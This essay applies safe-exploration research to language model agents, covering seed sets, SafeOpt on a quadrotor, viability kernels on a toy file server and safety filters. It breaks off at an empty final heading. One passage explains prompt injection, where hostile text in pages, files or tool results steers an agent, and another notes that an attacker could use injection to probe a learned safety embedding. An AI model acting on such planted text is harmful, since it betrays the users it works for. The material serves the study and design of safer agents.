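# Where the initial safe set comes from for language model agents

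## What a safe starting set is and why learning methods need one

Safe exploration is the branch of machine learning concerned with systems that learn by acting and must not cause serious harm while they learn. Most of its methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Trial and error works well for finding actions that earn high rewards, but a program that relies on it learns that an action is disastrous only by causing the disaster. Methods that carry a safety guarantee therefore mostly start from behaviour that people already accept as harmless and work outwards from it. For example, *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) tested several applications, including the choice of spinal cord stimulation patterns, where a physician can start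 with treatments close to those already known to be safe.

A safe starting set is much harder to specify for a language model agent, a program in which a language model runs commands, edits files and uses the web on someone's behalf. The agent's possible actions are almost unlimited, and many of their effects are hard to predict.

### Why trial and error is not enough

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a simple problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has observed indicates which is which. The agent may miss out on the high reward if it tries neither action, but trying one may leave it with low reward permanently.

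Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, either because the environment resets after each attempt or because the agent can always get back to where it was. That assumption is reasonable for a board game or a simulator, but not for a car on a road, since driving well after a crash doesn't make up for it. Plaut and colleagues divide the remaining solutions into those that use prior knowledge, such as a policy that is fully safe from the start, and those that rely on outside help.

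Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how often an agent needs to ask a mentor what to do in order to avoid catastrophe. Each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's score is the product of those probabilities, so one near-certain disaster brings the score close to zero. They proved that, in the worst case, an agent that asks more and more rarely is almost sure to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent can safely ask less often only if, roughly, the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes. The proof also relies on local generalization, which means that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, with the loss at most a constant times the distance between the two.

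An agent with a mentor still needs trusted behaviour. The mentor supplies it one step at a time, and must know the safe action when the agent asks.

### The vocabulary, on a frozen lake

Suppose an angler wants to ice fish on an unfamiliar lake. Her *state* is the spot where she stands. An *action* is a step in some direction. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "follow the flags out and back". The *failure set* is the set of harmful states she must never reach, here the spots where the ice gives way. She has to explore because she has no map of these spots.

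The *seed set* is the set of actions or states that somebody accepts as safe before any learning or exploration begins. On the lake, it might be a strip along the shore where a neighbour drilled test holes that morning. A *seed policy* is a complete way of behaving that somebody accepts as safe before learning begins, such as following the flagged route. With a seed set, the angler knows where she may stand but must still choose her steps. A seed policy specifies what she should do at every spot she might reach.

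She can work outwards from the strip. Suppose she needs eight centimetres of ice, one hole shows twelve, and the thickness of this lake's ice never changes by more than one centimetre per metre. Then the ice will hold her anywhere within four metres of the hole, and she can walk there, drill again and repeat the calculation. SafeOpt, an algorithm by Sui and colleagues, uses the same idea. It needs a safe place to start and a measure of distance over which safety changes slowly.

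Thick ice is still not enough, because the angler could slide down a bank onto a firm patch that she cannot leave without crossing thin ice. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) accounts for this risk in its method for a rover exploring unknown terrain. The rover may enter a new state only if the state meets the safety threshold, the rover can reach it from states already classified as safe, and a route leads back through safe states. The paper calls the goal of safe exploration "hopeless" for an agent that does not start somewhere safe.

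### The loop of a language model agent

A language model by itself only produces text. Surrounding software turns it into an agent by running a loop. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, and the model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. A *tool call* is one use of a tool, such as running a command, editing a file or opening a page.

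Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes a short session in its developer documentation. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures. It reads the source and test files, edits the source, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The agent then ends the loop with a message that contains no tool call. Larger jobs can take dozens of tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that tool calls by OpenAI's coding agent Codex change the user's machine, and that the main output is often the code the agent has written there rather than the closing message.

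The terms used for the lake also apply to language model agents, though less neatly. The action is the tool call, and the policy is how the model and its software respond to a given input. The state is harder to define. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, take the model's natural state to be the whole transcript of prompts, calls and replies so far, which has no fixed size. The transcript also leaves out things the agent has not seen, such as unopened files and the servers it is about to contact, which can affect what the next command will do.

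A *safety filter*, also called a shield, checks each action the model requests before it is executed and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. Claude Code lets developers add such a check before a tool runs. If the check rejects the call, the model receives a rejection message and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Other filters switch to a prepared behaviour, called the fallback policy. Such controls cover only the calls that pass through them. Bolin notes that in Codex, the sandbox that restricts file and network access applies to the agent's own command tool, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

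The loop also lets outsiders influence the agent through *prompt injection*, which is text placed in a file, page or tool result to make the agent follow an outsider's instructions. OpenAI compares it to phishing, with the model in place of the person who receives the email. The attack is possible because the result of a tool call joins the same stream of text as the user's request. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that it "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". Filtering out suspicious phrases will not solve the problem, since OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. This is a problem for a seed set because opening a web page changes nothing on the user's machine but may change every action that follows.

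### Four questions for any proposed seed

Safety proofs rarely establish that the starting set is safe, because they take it as given. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes in its theorem that a safe policy exists, and suggests getting one from recorded data or a simulator. If the recorded data are misleading or the simulator is wrong, the theorem is still true, but the system may do harm. So it matters a good deal whether the assurance that the set is safe comes from an engineer with test results, a calculation from a model of the system, a vendor's list or another language model.

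A safe starting set also has to stay safe after the first step. An agent can have done nothing dangerous so far and still be in a state where it can't avoid failure later. Control theorists have exact tools for this problem. The viability kernel is the set of all states from which some choice of actions avoids failure forever. A barrier function assigns each state a number whose sign shows whether the state is inside a given region, and it comes with a condition that keeps the system in that region. Both tools need a description of how actions change the state, which a list of individually permitted commands doesn't provide.

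An agent may be able to enlarge its safe set using only actions already known to be safe, but the starting set determines how far it can get. Similarly, someone who walks only on solid ice can't reach good ice on the far side of a lake if a channel of open water divides it. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) states the general limit that exploration cannot discover safe policies disconnected from the known ones if reaching them requires passing through policies that might be unsafe. A starting set can therefore be entirely safe and still permanently limit which other safe policies the agent can find.

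The last question is whether the set allows useful work. It is the easiest to forget, because a seed can do well on the others and still fail this one completely. Staying on the shore is such a seed. Anyone will vouch for it, and it remains safe all day. The formal requirements allow it too, since Turchetta and colleagues observe that a single state with an action leading back to itself is a valid seed for their method. The equivalent for a language model agent is a filter that permits only stopping and handing control to a person. Baheri and Wei show that this filter meets any limit on risk, however strict, and call it "safe and useless". They assume that stopping is always safe, which is reasonable for an agent that has only been reading but less so for one that stops halfway through moving a company's database.

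Less extreme seeds also limit what an agent can get done, though less severely. The best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, so *ActSafe* (2024), a method for exploring under safety constraints, uses its early episodes to expand the set before it pursues reward. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that imitating old behaviour is safe, but too much caution discourages exploration. Judging a seed therefore requires knowing what an agent confined to it could get done, as well as whether it is safe.

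### What makes code and web agents different from robots

A robot's settings are numbers, and a small change in a motor command usually has a small effect. Commands to a computer are text, with no natural distance between them. On a Linux machine, `rm -r ~/old` deletes a folder named "old", but with one extra space, `rm -r ~ /old` starts deleting the user's entire home folder. Because such a small edit can make a safe command dangerous, a learning method can't infer that a command is safe from its similarity to one known to be safe.

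Software can, however, turn any text into a list of numbers and measure distances between the lists. Plaut and colleagues require only that some such representation exists in which similar situations call for similar actions. This is a weaker requirement than a distance measure for raw text, but someone still has to show that a representation meets it for shell commands, and the stray space example suggests that this would be hard.

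The opposite problem is that commands which look nothing alike can do the same thing. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) use this to prove that no algorithm can predict, for every agent, whether it will do harm. They start with a program known to be dangerous and count as dangerous all of the infinitely many programs that behave identically. An agent could run a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, run the dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will do harm requires predicting whether the harmless program finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve for all programs. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes answerable in principle, but Franco and Gershenson show that it remains intractable.

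The theorem concerns deciding every case correctly, which a seed set does not have to do. A seed set can leave out any number of harmless actions as long as it includes no harmful ones, and a filter can refuse any action it does not recognise. This makes the agent less useful, but the proof cannot establish by how much in practice.

A language model agent can also affect people and systems far from where it runs. A robot arm mostly affects what is within its reach, and a fence can keep people away from it. An agent with an internet connection sends messages, places orders and changes records on machines that belong to others, and nobody can reverse some of those actions, such as a wired payment. This makes it harder to decide who may vouch for a starting set. Franco and Gershenson describe two people, Alice and Bob, who agree that a program is safe because neither can see any direct effect,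 while it harms a third person, Eve. The user and the vendor of an agent could easily be in the same position as Alice and Bob.

Finally, harm includes disclosure as well as damage. An agent can harm its user by sending a file to the wrong address, even if it leaves every file intact. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) formally models an agent that handles a calendar and email, and one of the model's failure conditions is that private data reaches an unauthorized tool. Reading a private note and sending an email can each look ordinary, but emailing the note's contents can leak private data. A starting set made of individually harmless tool calls can therefore contain a harmful sequence, unless the agent's state records what it has already read.

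## Tuning a quadrotor from settings an engineer had already tested

A quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, is a good first case because its safe starting set can be as simple as one pair of numbers. Engineers who tune its controller by hand fly, adjust the numbers and fly again, and a bad adjustment can crash the aircraft. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended SafeOpt to handle several safety constraints at once and tried it on harder manoeuvres.

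### The task and the starting pair

In the simplest test, the controller had to move the drone one metre sideways and hold it there. It repeatedly calculated how far the drone should tilt:

tilt = *k*₁ × (distance from the target) + *k*₂ × (speed)

*k*₁ sets how strongly the controller pushes the drone toward the target, and *k*₂ damps the drone's speed. Overhead cameras tracked each flight for five seconds, and the researchers scored it by penalising distance from the target, speed, tilt, rotation and control effort. They could not calculate the best values because the drone's onboard software was proprietary and they had no model of it.

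The search covered 10,000 pairs, with both numbers between −0.6 and 0.1, including some that were certain to crash the drone. The seed set contained only (−0.4, −0.4). With this pair the drone was stable but performed poorly, and lowering the numbers further made it unstable. A pair determines what the controller does in every situation, so the single pair in the seed set is also a seed policy.

Berkenkamp and colleagues assume the starting pair is safe, and note that a simulation or knowledge of the domain can often supply settings that are safe but perform poorly. An unstable drone usually scores much worse over a long enough flight, so they counted a new pair as safe if it did not perform significantly worse than the starting pair. For this comparison they also needed the starting pair's score from a real flight. They had to set the threshold slightly below that score, because without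 a margin the algorithm could never have accepted any neighbouring pairs.

### How SafeOpt chooses the next flight

SafeOpt predicts the scores of untried pairs with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from a few noisy measurements. For each pair the model gives a best estimate and a standard deviation, which is small near pairs that have already flown and larger further away. In the quadrotor tests, the lower confidence bound was the estimate minus two standard deviations, and the upper bound was the estimate plus two. Each round has five steps:

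1. The algorithm updates the bounds with the result of the latest flight.
2. It works out which pairs now belong to the safe set.
3. Within that set, it finds the pairs that might enlarge it. A pair qualifies if a score as high as its upper bound would bring in at least one new pair.
4. It also finds the safe pairs that might be the best. These are the pairs whose upper bound is at least as high as every safe pair's lower bound.
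5. Among all the pairs found in steps 3 and 4, it selects the one with the widest gap between its bounds, and the drone flies it.

The second step uses an expansion rule from Sui and colleagues, which is the ice calculation in general form. A new setting *a′* joins the safe set if some setting *a* already in the set satisfies

*l*(*a*) − *L* × *d*(*a*, *a′*) ≥ *h*

Here *l*(*a*) is the lower bound at *a*, *d* is the distance between the two settings and *h* is the safety threshold. *L*, the Lipschitz constant, is the most the score can change per unit of distance.

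Suppose the threshold is 0, the lower bound at *a* is 0.6 and *L* is 2. Performance can then fall by 0.6 only over a distance of at least 0.3, so the rule accepts every setting within 0.3 of *a*. If the upper bound at *a* is 1.0, a very good result from another flight there could increase that distance to 0.5, so *a* is worth testing again.

The calculation depends heavily on *L*. If the true value is 5, a setting 0.3 away could score as low as −0.9, and the drone might crash on a setting that the rule accepted. A cautious engineer could use 6 instead, but then the reach shrinks to 0.1 and the search needs many more flights.

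When there are several constraints, a new setting must pass the test for each one. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses in advance, every flight then satisfies every constraint. They also prove that after a finite number of flights the search comes within a chosen tolerance of the best setting it can safely reach. Both results assume that the seed is safe, that the measurement noise is well behaved and that the score varies as regularly as the statistical model requires.

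### Thirty safe flights and a crash

In the one-metre test, the drone flew 30 times and no pair fell below the safety threshold. The algorithm first tried pairs close to the starting one, then tried pairs farther away to enlarge the safe set, and finally concentrated on the most promising area. The best pair moved the drone quickly and smoothly. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that an ordinary optimiser of the same family would have started with (0.1, 0.1), the pair with the most uncertain prediction, and that this pair makes the drone unstable.

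In a later test, Berkenkamp and colleagues switched to a nonlinear controller with two different settings, a time constant that determines how quickly the drone reacts and a damping ratio. They scored each flight only by the drone's average distance from where it should have been, and used that score as the sole safety constraint. Aggressive settings scored well because they moved the drone quickly, but they also amplified noise in the sensor readings. The search moved towards shorter time constants until the drone crashed seriously. The starting pair was safe, but the score did not reflect the danger of shorter time constants. The score in the earlier test had also penalised tilt and rotation, so unstable flying lowered it.

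The researchers then limited how fast the drone could rotate to 0.5 radians per second, since rapid rotation suggests that a drone is oscillating around its target. With this constraint, the search stopped before it reached unsafe settings. When the drone flew a circle with a radius of one metre, they kept the same limit and also capped the average tracking error at 0.2 metres. Starting from what it had learned at 1 metre per second, the algorithm found safe settings for speeds up to 1.8 metres per second.

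These flights had a weaker guarantee than the theorem provides. Berkenkamp and colleagues found it hard to specify a suitable *L*, so they accepted a setting whenever the model's lower bound was above the threshold. They prove that this version is still safe if the bounds are wide enough, but they no longer guarantee that it explores every safe setting within reach. They also fixed the bounds at two standard deviations, which roughly limits the chance of failure on each flight rather than over the whole series.

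Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) also call *L* a difficult tuning parameter and do without it in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*. The statistical model still assumes smoothness without *L*. Before the one-metre flights, the quadrotor researchers had to specify in the model that a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in either number could change performance greatly. They kept such values fixed during the search because adjusting them to the incoming data could have made the safety bounds wrong.

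### Why the seed limits the result

SafeOpt cannot cross a band of unsafe settings. As the search approaches the band, the safety margin and the distance that the expansion rule covers both shrink towards zero. The theorem therefore compares the result only with settings that the search can safely reach from the seed.

In *GoSafe*, Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) used a fallback policy to search beyond the original safe region. They tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven arm that must keep a pole balanced upright. GoSafe first runs SafeOpt in the original safe region. It then learns the positions and speeds from which a known safe controller can still recover the pendulum. Finally, it tries controllers from outside the safe region, and switches to a known safe one if the pendulum gets close to a state from which it could not recover.

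Most of these trials ended early with a switch to the fallback. GoSafe eventually found a second safe region, which contained a slightly better controller than the best in the first. The pole did not drop in any run. A competing method that only discouraged failures found a similar controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. GoSafe used 100 trials just to learn where recovery was possible.

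This kind of fallback works only if there is warning before harm occurs. The pendulum's sensors reported its state 50 times a second, which left time to switch controllers. Software can stop a shell command partway through, but the command may already have deleted files or sent a message.

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, avoid the problem of gaps by requiring a larger seed. Their method samples the seed at random until it has learned enough about the safety function to predict it elsewhere. Given the function's general form, the learner can work out the rest from enough safe measurements, just as two accurate measurements determine a straight line everywhere, including on the far side of a gap.

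The seed must contain enough different actions to determine every unknown coefficient. A quadratic function of two settings requires six suitable actions, and one of ten settings requires 66. The drone's score in the one-metre test was roughly quadratic, so this method would have needed about six safe pairs, whereas SafeOpt needed one. For functions that are smooth but have no simple formula, the number grows very steeply with the number of settings. In simulations, the method did poorly with a small seed but outperformed the SafeOpt family with a large one.

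### When one action affects the next

Each quadrotor flight repeated the same manoeuvre, and a poor flight did not change the task for the next one. Sui and colleagues assume this in SafeOpt, where decisions do not change the state of the system. Shell commands often do change it, so a learner that issues them risks reaching a state it cannot leave.

SafeMDP, the method of Turchetta and colleagues, also requires a safe route back. They tested it on elevation data for a 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars. A simulated rover moved one metre at a time and had to avoid slopes it could not climb. The patch had a steep hill in one corner and a crater in another that the rover could enter but not leave.

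SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. Without the return requirement, the rover never tried a forbidden slope but soon got stuck in a place with no safe path to its next target. With the return requirement but no slope limit, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

SafeMDP can check for a route back because it is given in advance the square each move leads to, and has to learn only the heights. An agent at a command line doesn't have this information. It may be unable to predict what a script will do before running it, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. One response is to restrict the agent to actions that somebody can undo, but this has its own difficulties.

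### Testing the premises on shell commands

A harmless experiment shows how far shell commands are from meeting SafeOpt's premises. Take a practice file called `notes.txt` with 1,000 lines in it, and two commands that differ by one character:

- `echo done >> notes.txt` adds the word "done" as a new line at the end.
- `echo done > notes.txt` replaces the whole file with the word "done".

SafeOpt first needs a repeatable measurement of safety. The shell's usual report of success or failure does not distinguish these two commands, because both succeed. A better measurement is the fraction of the original lines that survive, which is 1 for the first command and 0 for the second. Someone would have to run each command on a fresh copy of the file, because the second command leaves almost nothing in it for a later run to delete.

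Disposable copies work well for files on one machine, but they cannot show how an email will affect its recipient. The measurement also has to capture the right harm, as the drone crash showed. A command that sends `notes.txt` to a stranger would get a perfect score even though it exposes the file's contents.

The premise about distance is the easiest to meet. The number of single-character edits needed to turn one command into another is a proper distance, and the two `echo` commands are one edit apart.

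The score falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of one character, so *L* must be at least 1 per character. If a safe command must preserve at least 90% of the lines, the command with `>>` has a margin of 0.1. The expansion rule then accepts only commands within 0.1 characters of it, but every other command is at least one character away. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the reach stays below one character for any threshold above zero. SafeOpt would remain safe, but it would never add a command to its seed.

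Shell commands satisfy the smoothness assumption in a narrow sense, because there are only finitely many commands up to a given length, so some value of *L* is large enough to cover them all. Sui and colleagues note similarly that their own regularity condition holds automatically for a finite set of decisions if the statistical model is flexible enough. But an *L* large enough to satisfy the assumption can be too large to be useful. Turchetta and colleagues give a safety measure with sudden jumps as a case where safe exploration is impossible without prior knowledge.

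The same command can also be safe in one place and harmful in another. `echo done > notes.txt` destroys nothing if `notes.txt` does not exist yet, but it erases the contents of an existing file. Berkenkamp and colleagues add outside conditions, such as flying speed or battery level, to their model as a "context". Their proof assumes that at least one safe setting is known in every context, and they suggest that the algorithm could stop and ask an expert when no safe setting is known. An agent's context would include every file and setting that could change the effect of a command.

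### Whether learned embeddings could supply the distance

Counting characters is a crude way to compare commands, and a defender of SafeOpt could reasonably propose using embeddings. Embeddings are lists of numbers made from text, usually by a neural network that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Engineers could train a network on the effects of commands instead, by running millions of them on disposable machines and recording what changed. Such a network might place `>` and `>>` far apart and two differently worded commands for listing a folder close together.

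This would be an improvement, but a useful embedding does not necessarily support a safety guarantee. The expansion rule needs a limit on how much harm can change with distance, and that limit must hold for every pair of commands the rule might compare. A network that places 99.9% of commands correctly could still put a destructive command next to a harmless one. Tests on a sample of commands can reveal such errors but cannot rule them out. SafeOpt would probably run into them because it deliberately tries actions its model is uncertain about, and an outsider could search for them using prompt injection.

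The embedding would have to represent the situation as well as the command, including whether a file already exists and what a remote server will do with a request. The agent cannot see some of these facts. Someone would also have to establish a value of *L* before the agent starts exploring, and show that it lets the agent reach new commands worth running rather than only trivial variations on the seed.

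Embeddings are also difficult to work with because they typically contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. According to *ActSafe*, methods that explicitly maintain and expand a safe set, as SafeOpt does, are limited to policies with few adjustable numbers. *ActSafe* avoids keeping such a set by learning a model of how the system responds, and its practical version can learn from camera images. Its theory still assumes a safe seed and a system whose behaviour changes smoothly. Under Amani and colleagues' condition, the seed would need 501,501 suitably different safe commands if harm were a quadratic function of an embedding with 1,000 numbers.

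A suitable embedding may still be achievable for a narrow set of commands on a machine that engineers can reset. But an embedding that reliably tracked differences in harm would already contain most of the information needed to tell which commands are dangerous. The seed would supply only a reference point, and the agent's safety would depend mainly on the people who chose the training commands and decided what to count as harm.

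## Computing the viability kernel of a small file server

The quadrotor researchers began with a pair of settings they already had reason to trust. For some systems, engineers can calculate a safe set instead. The calculation needs a failure set and a table of effects, which lists every result that each action can have in each state. It does not compare commands by distance, so it avoids the trouble SafeOpt has with `>` and `>>`.

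The viability kernel is the largest safe set that these two inputs allow. It contains every state from which the agent can avoid failure forever. In *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Holderian case*, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre credit the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin with introducing it in control theory. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) require policies that choose actions partly at random to avoid the failure set with probability one.

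Sets smaller than the kernel can be safe too. A *viability domain* is any set of acceptable states in which every state has an action that keeps the system inside the set. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), which applies the theory to managing ecosystems, notes that the kernel is the union of all viability domains. Any of them could serve as a seed set that stays safe after the first step.

### Five states and an unreliable command

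Suppose an agent looks after the files on a small server. It can work on a copy, put the result into production, and free up disk space by dropping the backup, which also schedules a deletion. The server is always in one of five states:

| State | Situation | Actions and their results |
|---|---|---|
| C | The agent is working on a copy | Stay → C; deploy → P |
| P | The files are in production, with a backup | Return → C; drop the backup → Q |
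| Q | The server has a deletion scheduled | Cancel → P; wait → R |
| R | The deletion is running | Any action → X |
| X | The data are lost | None |

The failure set contains only X. The algorithm for the kernel has three steps:

1. Start with every state outside the failure set.
2. Remove each state that has no action whose every possible result stays in the current set.
3. Repeat the second step until a round removes nothing.

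To be in the kernel, a state needs only one action whose possible results are all acceptable, because the agent can choose its action but not which result follows.

The first round starts with C, P, Q and R, and removes R because every action there leads to X. In the second round, "wait" in Q leads outside the set, but Q stays because "cancel" still leads to P. This round removes no states, so the calculation ends with C, P and Q as the kernel. The agent may take any listed action in C or P, but in Q it must cancel.

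Now suppose "cancel" sometimes fails because the deletion has already started, so it can lead to either P or R. The first round goes as before, since R is still in the set when the algorithm checks Q. In the second round, R is gone and both of Q's actions can lead there, so the algorithm removes Q. The third round removes nothing, which leaves C and P. The fault in "cancel" also makes dropping the backup in P unsafe, because that leads to Q. In P, the agent may therefore only return to the copy.

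An engineer who stopped after the first round would have kept Q and let the agent drop the backup. After *k* rounds, the remaining states are those from which the agent can guarantee at least *k* more steps without failure, though failure may be unavoidable later. If the deletion took 30 steps to destroy the data and nobody could interrupt it, Q would remain in the set for 30 rounds and be removed in the 31st. The calculation is finished only when two successive rounds give the same set. With five states, this takes at most five rounds.

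The algorithm treats a "cancel" that fails once in a thousand attempts the same as one that fails half the time. This strictness may be reasonable because, if the failures are independent, even the more reliable command has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts. An agent with a 5% limit on its total risk could use it at most 51 times. A calculation that allows small probabilities of failure therefore has to include how long the agent will run.

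### Who vouches for the table

The algorithm derives the safety of C and P from only the failure set and the table of effects, so nobody has to declare either one safe in advance. The people who write those two inputs therefore vouch for the result. If the table lists "cancel" as reliable when it is not, the calculation returns C, P and Q without any warning.

The failure set can also be wrong. In the example, it covers data loss but not disclosure. If the files contain customers' addresses and production is a public website, "deploy" exposes the addresses while every file remains intact. Adding P to the failure set would leave only C in the kernel.

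An untested command can have the same effect. Suppose nobody knows what "return" does on this server, so the table has to allow for any result, including X. If "cancel" is also unreliable, P has no safe action left and is removed in the third round. The agent may then stay in C but not deploy. If "cancel" is reliable, P stays in the kernel, because the agent can avoid "return" forever by repeatedly dropping the backup and cancelling the deletion. This loop is safe according to the table but pointless, and the algorithm doesn't check whether the agent gets any work done.

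Engineers can test uncertain commands on a disposable server or estimate their effects from logs. Estimates need a margin for error. Baheri and Wei tested a calculation that treated estimated effects as exact, and it certified zero risk even though an adversary caused harm in every run.

The table also grows quickly. A server described by 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of 30 files has a backup, has more than a billion possible states. An engineer would have to group many of these states, putting states in the same group only if the same actions have the same possible results in each.

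### Approximating the kernel from above and from within

For a machine whose position and speed vary continuously, the exact calculation may need infinitely many rounds, as *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) points out. Engineers then have to approximate the kernel, and it matters whether the approximation is larger or smaller than the true kernel.

The algorithm approaches the kernel from above, so each intermediate set contains the whole kernel and perhaps some states outside it. *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) describes such sets as "not very useful" for control, because the system may be unable to remain inside them. They still narrow the search for the kernel, since any state that a round has removed is certainly outside it.

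A seed set needs to approximate the viability kernel from within, so that it may omit safe states but contains no doomed ones. One way to calculate such a set is to use a deliberately pessimistic model. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) adds a disturbance to its model of a car and keeps only the states from which the car can cope with every disturbance up to a given size. The paper calls this set the discriminating kernel. Because zero disturbance is one of the possibilities, every state in the set also belongs to the ordinary kernel. Likewise, the file server states calculated to be safe when "cancel" is unreliable, C and P, are still safe if "cancel" always works.

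Another way is to start with a small safe set and enlarge it. *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) calls this approach "inside-out" and its own method "outside-in". On the file server, an engineer could start with C alone, because the agent can always stay there. The engineer could then add P, because "return" leads to C, and add Q if "cancel" reliably leads to P. Stopping early is harmless here, since each intermediate set is a viability domain.

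As with SafeOpt, however, the seed limits the result. Suppose the server also has a read-only archive mode that the agent can never leave. The archive is safe, so the outside-in algorithm keeps it, but a calculation that starts at C and adds only states with a reliable way back into the set will never include it.

### Learning the kernel from recorded steps

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) runs the outside-in rounds on recorded data instead of a table. In each round, a recorded step counts as a good example if it involved no violation and ended in a state that the previous round kept. A neural network learns from these examples which states to keep, and the next round uses its output. The method never has to try a dangerous action itself, although the recorded data may include some.

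Wang and Zhang tested the method on a simulated car that must steer around a circular obstacle at constant speed. They used 200,000 recorded steps and compared the learned set with one calculated numerically from the car's equations. Over three runs, the two sets overlapped by 99.34% on average. The network misclassified 0.42% of the unsafe states as safe and 0.62% of the safe states as unsafe. The share of unsafe states misclassified as safe fell sharply over the rounds, so stopping early would have produced too large a set.

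An older method in the same comparison, FISOR, rejected 5.52% of the safe states but accepted no unsafe ones. Its overlap was lower, at 94.48%, but for a seed set, rejecting safe states is a better kind of error than accepting unsafe ones. Wang and Zhang's method is deliberately biased toward keeping states, because a state wrongly removed in one round is never restored and can cause others to be removed, whereas a state wrongly kept may still be removed in a later round.

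In further simulations, the method controlled robots and cars in 17 benchmark tasks. Of the seven methods, it had the lowest average level of violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, and it met the benchmark's limit on every task. The limit allows some violations, and on most tasks the method's average was small but not zero.

The method needs logs that have the violations marked and include the actions that keep the system safe. If nobody had ever used "cancel" on the file server, the data would contain no evidence that an agent can leave Q safely. Wang and Zhang prove that their learned set lies inside the true kernel, assuming that each action has only one possible result in each state and that the network's errors stay within certain bounds.

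The unreliable "cancel" breaks the first of those conditions. Suppose agents in the logs cancel half the time when they are in Q, and "cancel" works nine times out of ten. Then 45% of the recorded steps from Q lead to P. In the experiments, a state stayed in the set if at least about 10% of its recorded steps led somewhere acceptable, so Q would stay. The agent could then drop the backup, although the exact algorithm forbids it and the next step carries at least a 10% chance of losing the data.

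### Learning a model, or learning from penalties

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) first learn a model of how the system responds, then train a safety filter inside that model, where failures do no real harm. The model is a group of seven neural networks, and wide disagreement among their predictions indicates that the model is unreliable. The filter has to avoid the failure set and any situation in which the model is too uncertain. As the agent gathers more data, the model becomes reliable in more situations and the filter allows more actions.

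The researchers tested this on two simulated machines, a cart that balances a pole while driving to a target and a two-legged walker. The method had at least a hundred times fewer failures during learning than the alternatives they tested. In the cart task, it failed at most once in each of its ten runs, even though the target was far outside the initial data. In the walker task, it learned a gait that was not in the initial data.

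The method starts from those initial data. The researchers collected 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker, without any safety constraints. For the cart, they used a controller that could balance it, with added noise and a random action at every second step. For the walker, they used a partly trained agent. The comparison counted failures only after this phase. Anyone applying the method to a real server would need a harmless way to collect the first few thousand steps.

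The filter also checks only about 100 steps ahead on average. Eisele and colleagues explain that they cannot guarantee safety forever when random disturbances have no upper limit. A hundred steps is a long time for a falling pole, but on a server that erases dropped backups after a month, a filter with that horizon could approve an action that causes damage long after the horizon ends.

Massiani and colleagues train an agent to stay safe without calculating the kernel. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it reaches the failure set, and add a bonus for varying its actions. Near the failure set, fewer actions are safe and the agent can earn less of the bonus, so it tends to stay away. They prove that, with a large enough penalty, the trained agent's most likely action is always safe when the agent starts inside the kernel.

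One of their tests rewarded a simulated pendulum for leaning towards 40 degrees, an angle at which its motor was too weak to hold it. Agents trained with a larger bonus kept the pendulum closer to upright and withstood stronger random disturbances to their actions. In a test with a one-legged hopping robot, a large bonus also made the agent more robust, but some of the trained agents stood still.

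This approach needs a failure set and a penalty of the right size, and calculating that size requires already knowing a good deal about the system. With the simplest kind of penalty, the size needed grows exponentially with the number of steps the system can spend doomed before it fails. The file server can spend only one step doomed, in R. If the agent discounts future losses by 10% per step, a loss 30 steps away counts for only about 4% as much as an immediate loss, so the penalty would have to be about 24 times as large to have the same influence. The learned policy could serve as a seed policy for a real system, but the training should take place in a simulator because the agent learns about penalties by incurring them.

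### Whether an algorithm could check any permission system

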